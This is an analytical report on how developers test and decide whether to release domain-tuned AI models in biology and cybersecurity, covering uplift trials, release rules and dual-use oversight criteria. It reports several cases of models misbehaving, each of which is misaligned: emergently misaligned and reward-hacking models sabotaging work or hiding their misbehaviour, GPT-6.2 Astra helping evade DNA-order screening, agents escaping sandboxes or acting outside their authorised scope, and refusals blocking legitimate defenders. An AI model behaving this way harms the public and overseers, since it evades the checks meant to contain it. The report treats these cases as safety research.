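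OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 contains no refusal rates. GPT-5.5 declines sophisticated biology questions that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answers, so part of the gain in usefulness could come from fewer refusals. Fewer refusals are less likely to explain changes in the hazard scores, because OpenAI normally runs those tests on versions that almost never refuse. A fuller report would separately give the share of questions each model answered and its accuracy on those questions.

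### Testing with safeguards switched off

A more direct solution is to test a version that doesn't refuse. SecureBio calls a model "railfree" when it has no filters around it and no trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task in which the model had to get dangerous genetic sequences past the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. The safeguarded version refused outright. The railfree version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before, though its method would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out. SecureBio could not have measured this ability by testing only the safeguarded version.

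SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) covers tests of one version of the model with the biological filters off, a railfree version, and versions with all the safeguards customers would encounter. SecureBio received access on 26 October, about three weeks before the public release.

GPT-6.2 Astra was about as skilled as GPT-6 Astra. With the filters off, it scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 21.6%. It did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. On the screening task, the versions without guardrails scored 69.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio excluded refusals from its knowledge scores and noted that the scores therefore don't show how much help an ordinary user would get.

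The refusals had changed much more. Earlier OpenAI models, with their filters off, had refused the screening task every time, but the first GPT-6.2 Astra version refused only 2.1% of the time. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the evasion, and SecureBio noted that such help could carry over to a dangerous sequence. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time.

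Filters blocked the task throughout in the versions with full safeguards, so tests of the finished product alone would have missed that the model itself had nearly stopped refusing. This is especially relevant to specialised releases, where a developer may switch off filters for approved customers. A review needs to test the model without safeguards to measure its skill, with each safeguard alone to see what it contributes, and with all of them on to see what customers get.

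Safeguarded models also fail some tests. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested it on high-risk questions that a model should refuse and safe questions that it should answer. It refused 66% of the high-risk questions and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk questions.

### Trials with people

All these tests measure a model working alone, but the hazard depends on what a person can do with it. An uplift trial measures this by randomly assigning people to do the same task with or without the model.

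Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that model the reconstruction of a virus. Half used only the internet, while the others also had the best models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models gave no statistically significant advantage on the main measure, completion of the core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the full paper on the trial, adds that very few people in either group succeeded, which limits what the result can show. However, people with the models started more tasks and got further through them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any of the AI models.

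The result surprised some people because the models' test scores were so high. In reflections on the trial published by METR (2026), a researcher notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. On computer-based biology tests, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026).

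One explanation is that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge that text can't convey. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also a cause. They reviewed the laboratory notebooks and model conversations for one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could work, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate among people with a workable plan could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted.

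According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A 2025 trial that found little uplift is therefore weak evidence that a domain-tuned model from late 2026 adds little, especially when the tuning improves laboratory troubleshooting.

Planning trials are cheaper because they involve no laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe a trial at Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it, then used it to revise their plans the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

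Before the trial, Amazon set a threshold for material uplift. The model had to improve at least one score by a statistically significant amount, and by at least a tenth of that score's range, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. In biology, experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction, but the model produced no material uplift. After Amazon added safeguards and retested, the radiological result also fell below the threshold. Requiring the model to pass both comparisons guards against false alarms, but it could miss a model that helps people only to write new plans or only to improve old ones.

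The newest trial, published by Reflection AI in November 2026, is also one of the smallest. It compared Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Twenty people with no scientific education, ten using each model, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. An expert graded each plan against 14 indicators. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the group's total.

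Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant. Only one Beam user scored above zero, so seven of the ten Kimi users would have had to do so before a standard test of the two rates (Fisher's exact test) found a significant difference at the 5% level. Reflection also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't support this because it had no group with only the internet. The many zeros could mean that the task was too hard to finish in five hours with either model. Reflection also doesn't mention removing Beam's refusals for the trial, though anyone who downloads the weights could do so.

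Trials with experts are rarer. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November 2026 system card, cites an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. The exercise had no comparison group, so this is only their own estimate. Graders gave no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

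Results from different kinds of study are hard to combine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer work and laboratory work, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. Fine-tuning a biology model on protocols might change only the troubleshooting result.

None of these trials measured fine-tuning itself. That would take one group with the tuned model, one with the base model and preferably a third with neither. It would also take a lot of people. For a task that people either complete or fail, a common approximation for the number needed in each group is

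n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average success rate of the two groups and d is the difference the trial should be able to detect. If 10% succeed without any model and 25% with one, about 100 people per group are enough. If the base model already brings people to 25% and tuning raises that to 30%, the trial needs nearly 1,300 per group. A paired benchmark can detect a small change for very little money, but it can't show whether anybody in a laboratory would benefit. For a model whose base is already strong, a reviewer will usually have to infer the hazard from benchmarks and from trials of other models.

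### The worst case for open weights

Because anyone can fine-tune open weights, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in hazardous biology and, separately, in cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, data from the relevant field and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

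OpenAI compared the worst-case model with its o3 model, which it had rated below High, after removing o3's refusals. In biology it also used three Chinese open-weight models for comparison, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The worst-case model scored below o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was a point ahead. On SecureBio's tests it did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity it also scored below o3.

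OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this deliberate tuning had not brought the model to High capability in either field. OpenAI thought the release might add a little to the biological capability people could already download, and it published the weights.

The comparison with the other open models was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss because Wallace and colleagues had not tuned those models for harm or given them the same tools. Their scores therefore understated what an attacker could get from them, which made the extra risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was. In the longer term, an attacker with better training methods or more money could get further than OpenAI did in 2025. Other developers have also made progress. By November 2026, Reflection AI found that Beam and all twelve open models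 it was compared with beat the human experts' reference score on a test about dangerous human pathogens, which leaves a new open model less room to add marginal risk.

### Harm outside the tuned field

A paired comparison in biology can't show whether tuning changed the model's behaviour outside biology. OpenAI left results from other fields out of the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card because it considered the model's other capabilities comparable to those of GPT-5.5 and gave it the same safety training. However, researchers found in 2025 that models with similar capabilities can behave differently.

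In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the security flaw. The tuned model then gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

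The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a security class. That model did not show the effect, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself. This is encouraging for developers of cybersecurity models, who have to train on attack code, but they need to check that their examples make the legitimate purpose clear.

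Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and even a model with only half a billion parameters was susceptible. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

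Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that was given information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

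Most domain tuning uses correct, harmless data, and the usual problem is weaker refusals, without the strange hostility of the insecure-code model. Cisco's *State of AI Security* (2025) compared a Meta Llama 2 model with versions tuned for biomedicine, finance and law. The tuned versions were more than three times as likely to follow instructions designed to defeat their safeguards, and more than 22 times as likely to produce a harmful answer. Llama 2 is an old model, so these ratios may not hold for current ones.

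Later training can also shift refusals in newer models, even when developers are trying to preserve them. During one stage of training, Reflection AI measured a relative rise of 8.3% in Beam's refusals of harmful requests and a fall of 10.5% in its answers to harmless ones. The next stage, which merged this version with the company's other specialist models, partly undid both changes. GPT-6.2 Astra showed a larger shift when its refusals on the screening task nearly disappeared, although SecureBio did not establish the cause.

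A single safety test after tuning may also be unreliable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores varied surprisingly between runs, even with only trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A developer should therefore run the safety tests on the tuned model several times, including with the model working as an agent.

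## Weighing capability gains against hazard

Paired tests may find that a fine-tuned model is better than its base at the work customers want and also at the work an attacker would want. The scores can't settle whether to release it, so the reviewer also needs a rule for combining the two findings. There are three main candidates:

- **Threshold rule:** the developer releases the model only if safeguards bring the risk of severe harm below a fixed level, however large the benefit.
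- **Marginal-risk rule:** the developer compares the model with what people can already get and releases it if it adds little risk.
- **Balancing rule:** the developer estimates the expected benefit and the expected harm and releases the model if the benefit is larger.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that with existing tools the chance of somebody deliberately causing a pandemic is 1 in 10,000 a year, and that the pandemic would kill a million people. That makes 100 expected deaths a year before the new model exists. The extra harm from releasing a biology model is then

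extra expected deaths per year = p × S × u × a

where p is the yearly chance without the model, S is the number of deaths, u is the proportional rise in that chance if every would-be attacker had the model, and a is the share of would-be attackers who actually get it. Uplift here is a relative increase, so an uplift of 20% raises the yearly chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 10,000.

If the developer publishes the model openly, a is 1 and the extra harm is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 1, or 20 expected deaths a year. Suppose the model also speeds up drug research enough to save 5 lives a year. Under the balancing rule, the developer should not publish it.

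If the developer checks its customers and only 1% of would-be attackers get through, the extra harm falls to 0.2 expected deaths a year. Some small laboratories can't pass the checks either, so the benefit drops to 4 lives, still twenty times the harm. The balancing rule then favours release, unless the developer has underestimated the risk a hundredfold.

| Case | Extra expected deaths a year | Lives saved a year | Net lives saved |
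|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| Checked customers only | 0.2 | 4 | +3.8 |
| Checked customers, risk underestimated 100 times | 20 | 4 | −16 |

Three moderate errors could together make the risk estimate too low by a factor of 100. If the yearly chance is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the uplift is 80% rather than 20%, and 5% of attackers get through rather than 1%, the errors are factors of 5, 4 and 5, which multiply to 100. Experience would not expose the first error, because fifty years without such a pandemic would be 99.5% likely at the lower yearly chance and still about 97.5% likely at the higher one. The formula also assumes that every would-be attacker is equally dangerous, but the most capable group is probably also the one most likely to get past the checks. The benefit figure is uncertain too, since a single successful drug could save far more than 4 lives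 a year.

A threshold rule gives a steadier answer because it doesn't depend on the benefits. Suppose the limit is 1 extra expected death a year. Open release fails and the restricted release passes, whether the model saves no lives or 50 a year. A threshold doesn't protect against a hundredfold underestimate of the risk either, unless the developer builds in a margin. With a limit 100 times lower, at 0.01, the checks would have to keep out all but 1 in 2,000 would-be attackers.

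The marginal-risk rule depends on what other models are available. If another company's open-weight model already gives every attacker an uplift of 18%, the new model adds only 2 percentage points, or 2 expected deaths a year in an open release, and withholding it achieves much less. It is sensible to take this into account, but ten companies could each add 2 points to the previous release and together cause the full 20 expected deaths a year, without any single decision looking reckless.

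### What five developers' frameworks do with benefits

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a threshold rule with a marginal-risk exception. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but does not quantify this requirement. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objected in 2025 that without a stated level of assurance this "isn't much of a commitment". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi pointed out that the framework applies only to named and measurable threats, so it would not count a harm that nobody had described in a threat model, however large.

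OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it announces the change, and if its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but OpenAI could still be only slightly more careful than that company, and so could every other developer with the same rule.

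Benefits influence the choice of safeguards under OpenAI's framework. The advisory group tries to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so if two sets of safeguards are both good enough, it should prefer the one that disrupts honest users less. OpenAI's leadership is also free to consider benefits when it makes the final decision.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be a threshold rule, with an exception if a competitor passed a threshold without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version is closer to a marginal-risk rule, since Anthropic's commitment to delay a dangerous model now depends partly on whether the company is ahead of its rivals. The main benefit in this reasoning is keeping a careful developer at the frontier, and benefits such as drug discovery or software repair count for much less.

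Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 is mainly a threshold rule. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company releases it only after an internal body accepts the argument that the safeguards are adequate. The definitions of the misuse levels refer to additional expected harm, so they include a marginal comparison. The company considers benefits when it chooses how tightly to protect a model's weights, because it accepts that stricter security can slow innovation and reduce access.

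Meta's framework of February 2025 puts the most weight on marginal risk. Meta stops development if a model would uniquely enable one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, which is the top risk level, and withholds release if the model gives significant uplift towards one. A model that helps with something people can already do without it is much less likely to reach the top level. Meta wrote that it considers benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release a model, but its definitions of the risk levels don't include benefits.

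Microsoft's framework of the same month was the most explicit about benefits. The company's executives must see a case that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, and a case that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This seems the best design of the five for a fine-tuned model, since a version that hardly improves on its base can fail even when its safeguards are good. Much still depends on how strictly the executives apply the second test, because the company estimates both the benefits and the risk.

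### GPT-6 Cyber

Benefit and hazard are hard to weigh when they come from the same skill, as they do in GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026) describes a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find exploitable flaws and confirm that they are real. Customers want this confirmation because it tells them which flaws to fix first, but to provide it the model usually has to write a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in or take control.

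Mozilla classified all 81 of the previously unknown Firefox flaws as high severity. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) adds that the model found 30 known Firefox problems to be more serious than earlier reports had suggested. Mozilla had already used several generations of AI models to strengthen the browser, so capable earlier tools had missed the 81 flaws.

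Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a larger exercise that OpenAI ran in mid-October on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system used in Android phones, supercomputers and much of the internet's infrastructure. One group of AI agents picked out the 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws there in 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated virtual machines, then wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer. Many exploits shared an underlying cause, so there were 948 distinct flaws, and the system wrote a patch for each. People also reviewed the work, which was necessary because in an early run 20 of 200 claimed successes had used a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to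 be testing.

According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited only 166 with the same testing system. The Linux run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind.

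OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings to software maintainers, with proposed patches. By the end of its ten days of scanning and analysis, the maintainers had fixed 61 of the Linux flaws in the main version of the kernel and had provisional patches for another 43. People were reporting and discussing a further 299 in public. The Vanguard USA relays a CyberScoop report that the owners had patched all the vulnerabilities, but this doesn't fit those figures or OpenAI's statement that it was still sending reports.

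OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, High. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw on a remote computer, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%. In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the computers hosting them. The industrial security firm Dragos, quoted by Help Net Security, tested a model on a mock power plant with almost no instructions and said it found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the settings of protective relays, which cut the power when a fault occurs. ETV Bharat identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber.

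OpenAI ran a version of ExploitGym that included a service the model was not authorised to attack. Without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went outside its permitted scope in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. This is an important improvement because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face a few months earlier. The training included a simulation of that incident.

But the test measures whether the model stays within the limits its user has set. Someone with a stolen account could name a hospital's network as the authorised target, and a model that followed those limits perfectly would attack it. The fall from 5.51% to 0.07% therefore lowers the risk of accidents, but preventing deliberate misuse still depends on other safeguards, such as customer checks and monitoring.

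The three rules handle this case very differently. Under OpenAI's threshold rule, the Firefox repairs don't affect the decision, which depends on whether the safeguards are good enough for a Critical model. The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI thought Astra might have reached that level in August 2026, it paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on whether the new controls met a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself defines.

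The result of a marginal-risk rule depends on the test and the baseline model. On a test of finding flaws in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra found 32%, a moderate gain. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while the version of Astra available to approved defenders refused all of them. That is a very large change for a customer who already has Astra, but most of it may come from fewer refusals rather than greater capability. For an attacker who has neither model, the relevant baseline is the best open-weight model, which none of these tests includes.

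Weighing the benefit of a model that finds software flaws against its hazard requires an estimate of what would happen without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers would otherwise discover and use 10 out of 100 flaws within a year. The model finds all 100 and the maintainers publish fixes, but each fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. If attackers exploit 1 in 20 of these flaws before most users update, they use 5, half as many as without the model. If they exploit 1 in 5, they use 20, twice as many. This count is crude, because attackers can exploit an unknown flaw for much longer than a published one, but the benefit of a better flaw-finder depends heavily on how fast people install updates, which tests of the model cannot measure.

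### Whether defenders stay ahead

OpenAI justifies its cybersecurity models in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which predicts that attackers will use AI at unprecedented speed and scale and concludes that trusted defenders should have the strongest models first. Defenders do have some advantages, since they can search their own source code before they publish it, and one fix can protect every user. The low cost of finding each flaw also favours defenders as long as the strongest models are available only to approved customers.

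The weak point in the argument that these models help defenders is the delay between writing a fix and installing it. OpenAI's researchers warned that, for now, any well-resourced person with an ordinary account on a Linux machine missing the latest patches should be treated as having full control of it. They also expect that less capable models may be able to turn disclosed flaws into exploits within a few years. The argument is strongest for a browser such as Firefox, which normally updates itself, and much weaker for a factory controller that nobody has updated in ten years.

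Each generation of models can also exploit flaws that the previous one could not. A defender who had fixed everything GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit in the Linux kernel would still have had hundreds of flaws that GPT-6 Cyber could exploit. If attackers get a similarly capable model a year later, defenders need to fix those flaws within the year. This supports giving maintainers early access and money for repairs, but it is a weak argument for wide release. This reasoning hardly applies to biology, because no laboratory can protect the whole population against a new virus overnight.

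### The cost of turning researchers away

When a model refuses an honest request, a security flaw may go unfixed or an experiment may take longer. Supporters of permissive models argue that developers overlook this harm because bad answers, unlike refusals, can end up in the news. The argument has some force in cybersecurity, where a model that refuses every task on RemoteExploitBench can't help a defender confirm that a reported flaw is dangerous.

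Refusals hinder research less than their number suggests, because a refused researcher can often use another tool or do the work by hand. A developer can also answer approved users and refuse everyone else, but this still excludes people who can't get approval, such as an independent researcher with no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government bodies and essential services with limited resources, but the subsidy doesn't help someone who fails the approval checks.

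In the pandemic example, restricting access saved 1 fewer life a year but prevented 19.8 expected deaths. This was worthwhile because the uplift was 20%. If the uplift had been only 0.2%, open release would have caused 0.2 expected deaths a year and saved 5 lives, while restricted release would have caused almost none and saved 4, so the restriction would have done more harm than good. A developer that automatically restricts every model in a hazardous field will sometimes make this mistake, so it needs to estimate uplift even when caution seems to have no downside.

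### Diffuse benefits and rare disasters

The benefits of a biology or cybersecurity model are spread over millions of people, most of whom will never know they gained. The worst harms are rare and enormous. In a calculation of expected deaths, 20 deaths a year from pandemics count the same as 20 from ordinary illness, even though the pandemic figure represents one extra million-death pandemic every 50,000 years. Many people would reject that equivalence, because such a disaster also overwhelms hospitals and can bring down governments.

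A reviewer can give deaths in a catastrophe extra weight. In the restricted release, the model saves 4 lives and causes 0.2 expected deaths, so the decision changes once the reviewer counts a death in a catastrophe as more than 20 times as bad as another death. The weight is a moral judgement that no experiment can supply, but writing it down at least lets other people disagree with it.

The opposing argument is that lives saved in small numbers matter just as much and are easier to overlook. Nobody can name the patients whose records stayed private because Mozilla fixed a flaw. A reviewer who refused every tool with a tiny chance of contributing to a disaster would also have to refuse most of modern biology. This is a good objection to unlimited risk aversion, but it is less persuasive against a fixed limit that applies only to the most severe harms and lets reviewers weigh lesser harms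 against benefits as usual.

Cybersecurity and biology may also deserve different limits. OpenAI tracks a capability as a severe risk only if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Companies can often restore stolen or damaged data from backups, although an attack on a power grid could kill people before anyone repaired it. Nobody can reverse deaths from an engineered virus, and the virus may keep spreading after its maker loses control of it. Errors in biology are therefore more harmful, so a developer should want a larger margin there before relying on a favourable balance.

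### Who estimates the benefit

The company that estimates the benefit also sells the model, so a balancing rule gives it a reason to overestimate, and the available figures make that easy. The count of 948 Linux flaws could overstate the benefit, because an attacker needs an account on a machine before using any of them, and nobody knows how many attackers would ever have found. OpenAI calculated that the exploits would have been worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million at contest prices. Those prices reflect what a working exploit is worth to someone who wants one, so the same sum could also be a measure of the hazard.

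The best argument for leaving benefits out of the decision, as OpenAI's advisory group formally does, is that a company has a conflict of interest when it weighs the benefits of its own model. But a threshold rule doesn't remove that conflict, because the company's own staff still measure the hazard and judge the safeguards.

Outsiders can check some benefits better than others. Mozilla's account is more convincing than OpenAI's because Mozilla decided how severe the Firefox flaws were and shipped the fixes, though it is also one of the model's early users. Linux maintainers accept or reject patches in public, so anyone can count how many of the 948 proposed fixes they adopt. Biology has no comparable record in the short term because drug development is slow. The same difficulty affected a 2016 study of gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous to study them, and the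 study's assessment of benefits was largely qualitative.

A developer that wants to count benefits could publish its estimate before release, state what evidence would prove it wrong, and let customers or maintainers report the results. For GPT-6 Cyber, the useful evidence would be the share of disclosed flaws that users have patched after six months and the number that attackers exploited before users patched them.

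## Review criteria taken from dual-use research oversight

Biologists were debating how to weigh benefit against hazard long before language models were fine-tuned. In 2017 the US government set eight criteria that the riskiest pathogen experiments had to meet to receive public funding. A developer planning a domain-tuned model faces a similar decision, so these criteria are a natural starting point for a checklist. How the government applied them is also useful evidence.

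### From the Fink report to the 2026 policy

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they begin, such as those that would make a virus spread more easily or a vaccine fail. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. In 2007 the board adopted a definition of dual-use research of concern and seven categories of experiment that fall under it.

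Two episodes prolonged the debate over dual-use research. In 2005 scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, recount that the team added a statement of purpose late in revising its paper, citing both historical curiosity and public health protection. A few years later two groups altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between mammals. The US government responded with a 2012 policy covering 15 named agents and toxins, and in October 2014 it paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments.

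During the pause, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, commissioned a risk and benefit analysis from Gryphon Scientific, which later contributed to OpenAI's hazard tests. Gryphon's analysts found the data on human error in laboratories too poor to predict how often accidents would infect people, so they estimated how much worse an accident with an altered strain would be than the same accident with the natural one. AI developers now do much the same when they compare a tuned model with its base. For benefits, Gryphon's analysts asked whether another method could produce the same result, and their answers were mostly qualitative. NSABB drew on the analysis in May 2016 and concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

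The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, then set out the eight criteria in its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). The framework applied to pathogens that were likely to spread widely and cause severe disease and had been made more transmissible or more virulent.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged the earlier policies and kept seven of the eight criteria. President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Two days later, NIH told grant holders in its *Implementation Update* that the order superseded the agency's rules under the 2024 policy and that they should search their own projects for dangerous gain-of-function work.

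The policy now in force, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), replaced those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. According to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, NIH was keeping flagged projects on hold until it had its own rules.

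Under the 2017 framework, HHS could approve dangerous work if the benefits justified it. The 2026 policy instead bars federal funding for any research that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function, and an independent body reviews borderline projects to make sure they stay outside the definition. Benefits still count a little, because officials may weigh a project's contribution to vaccines or treatments when they judge its consequences, but overall the government has moved from balancing risks against benefits towards a fixed limit. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that infectious disease experts fear the limit will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

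Fine-tuning falls almost entirely outside the policy. The policy applies when a laboratory proposes to make a dangerous virus that a computer model helped design. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including building models and designing new agents on a computer, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. The 2024 policy had encouraged universities to review computational models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous agent, whoever paid for them.

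### The eight criteria

HHS required a project to meet all eight criteria, so a large benefit could not make up for an unsafe laboratory or an unexplored safer alternative. The 2026 policy omits this list, so the criteria no longer govern federal funding, but they are still a fuller checklist than AI developers use. For instance, the four grounds on which OpenAI's advisory group judges safeguards include neither benefits nor safer alternatives.

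| Criterion of 2017, in plain words | Result for fine-tuning | What a reviewer would check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent experts find the research scientifically sound | Carries over as it stands | People outside the project examine the training plan and the tests |
| 2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future pandemic | Fails | A capability threshold has to replace it |
| 3. The benefits to society justify the risks | Carries over changed | Evidence that the tuned model does better than its base at real work |
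| 4. No equally effective method is less risky | Carries over changed | Less hazardous data, search tools or a narrower task |
| 5. The investigator and institution can do the work safely | Carries over changed | The developer's record and the vetting of users |
| 6. The researchers will communicate results responsibly | Carries over changed | Whether to release the weights |
| 7. The funding allows continuing government oversight | Fails | Private developers rarely depend on federal grants |
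| 8. The research is ethically justifiable | Carries over as it stands | The same values, including who gets access |

The first criterion applies to AI unchanged, because a badly designed test is as useless in AI as in virology. However, few fine-tuning projects get this kind of independent review. For example, OpenAI's own staff ran the comparisons on GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

The second criterion guarded against taking large risks to study a pathogen that would never cause a pandemic. Reviewers could apply it only to a specific pathogen, and a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work is not limited to one. The government dropped this criterion in 2024.

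The eighth criterion lists values such as justice and scientific freedom, which apply to software too. Justice is a practical concern because approved access favours large institutions over small ones. But the criterion is so general that two reviewers could apply it honestly and disagree, so it is more useful for prompting discussion than for reaching a decision.

### Benefits that need evidence

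The benefit of a pathogen experiment was usually a vaccine that someone might develop from the results years later. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that scientists never agreed on how useful gain-of-function research was and that people can manipulate risk-benefit calculations. The late statement of purpose in the 1918 influenza paper is a reason to be wary of benefits that researchers describe after they have done the work.

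Grinbaum and Adomaitis think that language models make the problem worse, because developers build them without any particular purpose and their benefits are hard to quantify. This is a strong objection to applying criterion 3 to a general-purpose model, but it is much weaker for a domain-tuned model, which has intended customers, a field and a base model for comparison. A developer can make a specific claim, such as that chemists choose better drug candidates with the tuned model than with the base model, and test it.

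HHS also sensibly reviewed a project's hazards only after an independent scientific review had found the project worthwhile. A developer that followed this order would have to show that its fine-tuned model made a real gain over the base model before anyone discussed safeguards. GPT-Rosalind-5.5's small gain in genomics would not be enough on its own, though its larger gain in laboratory work might be.

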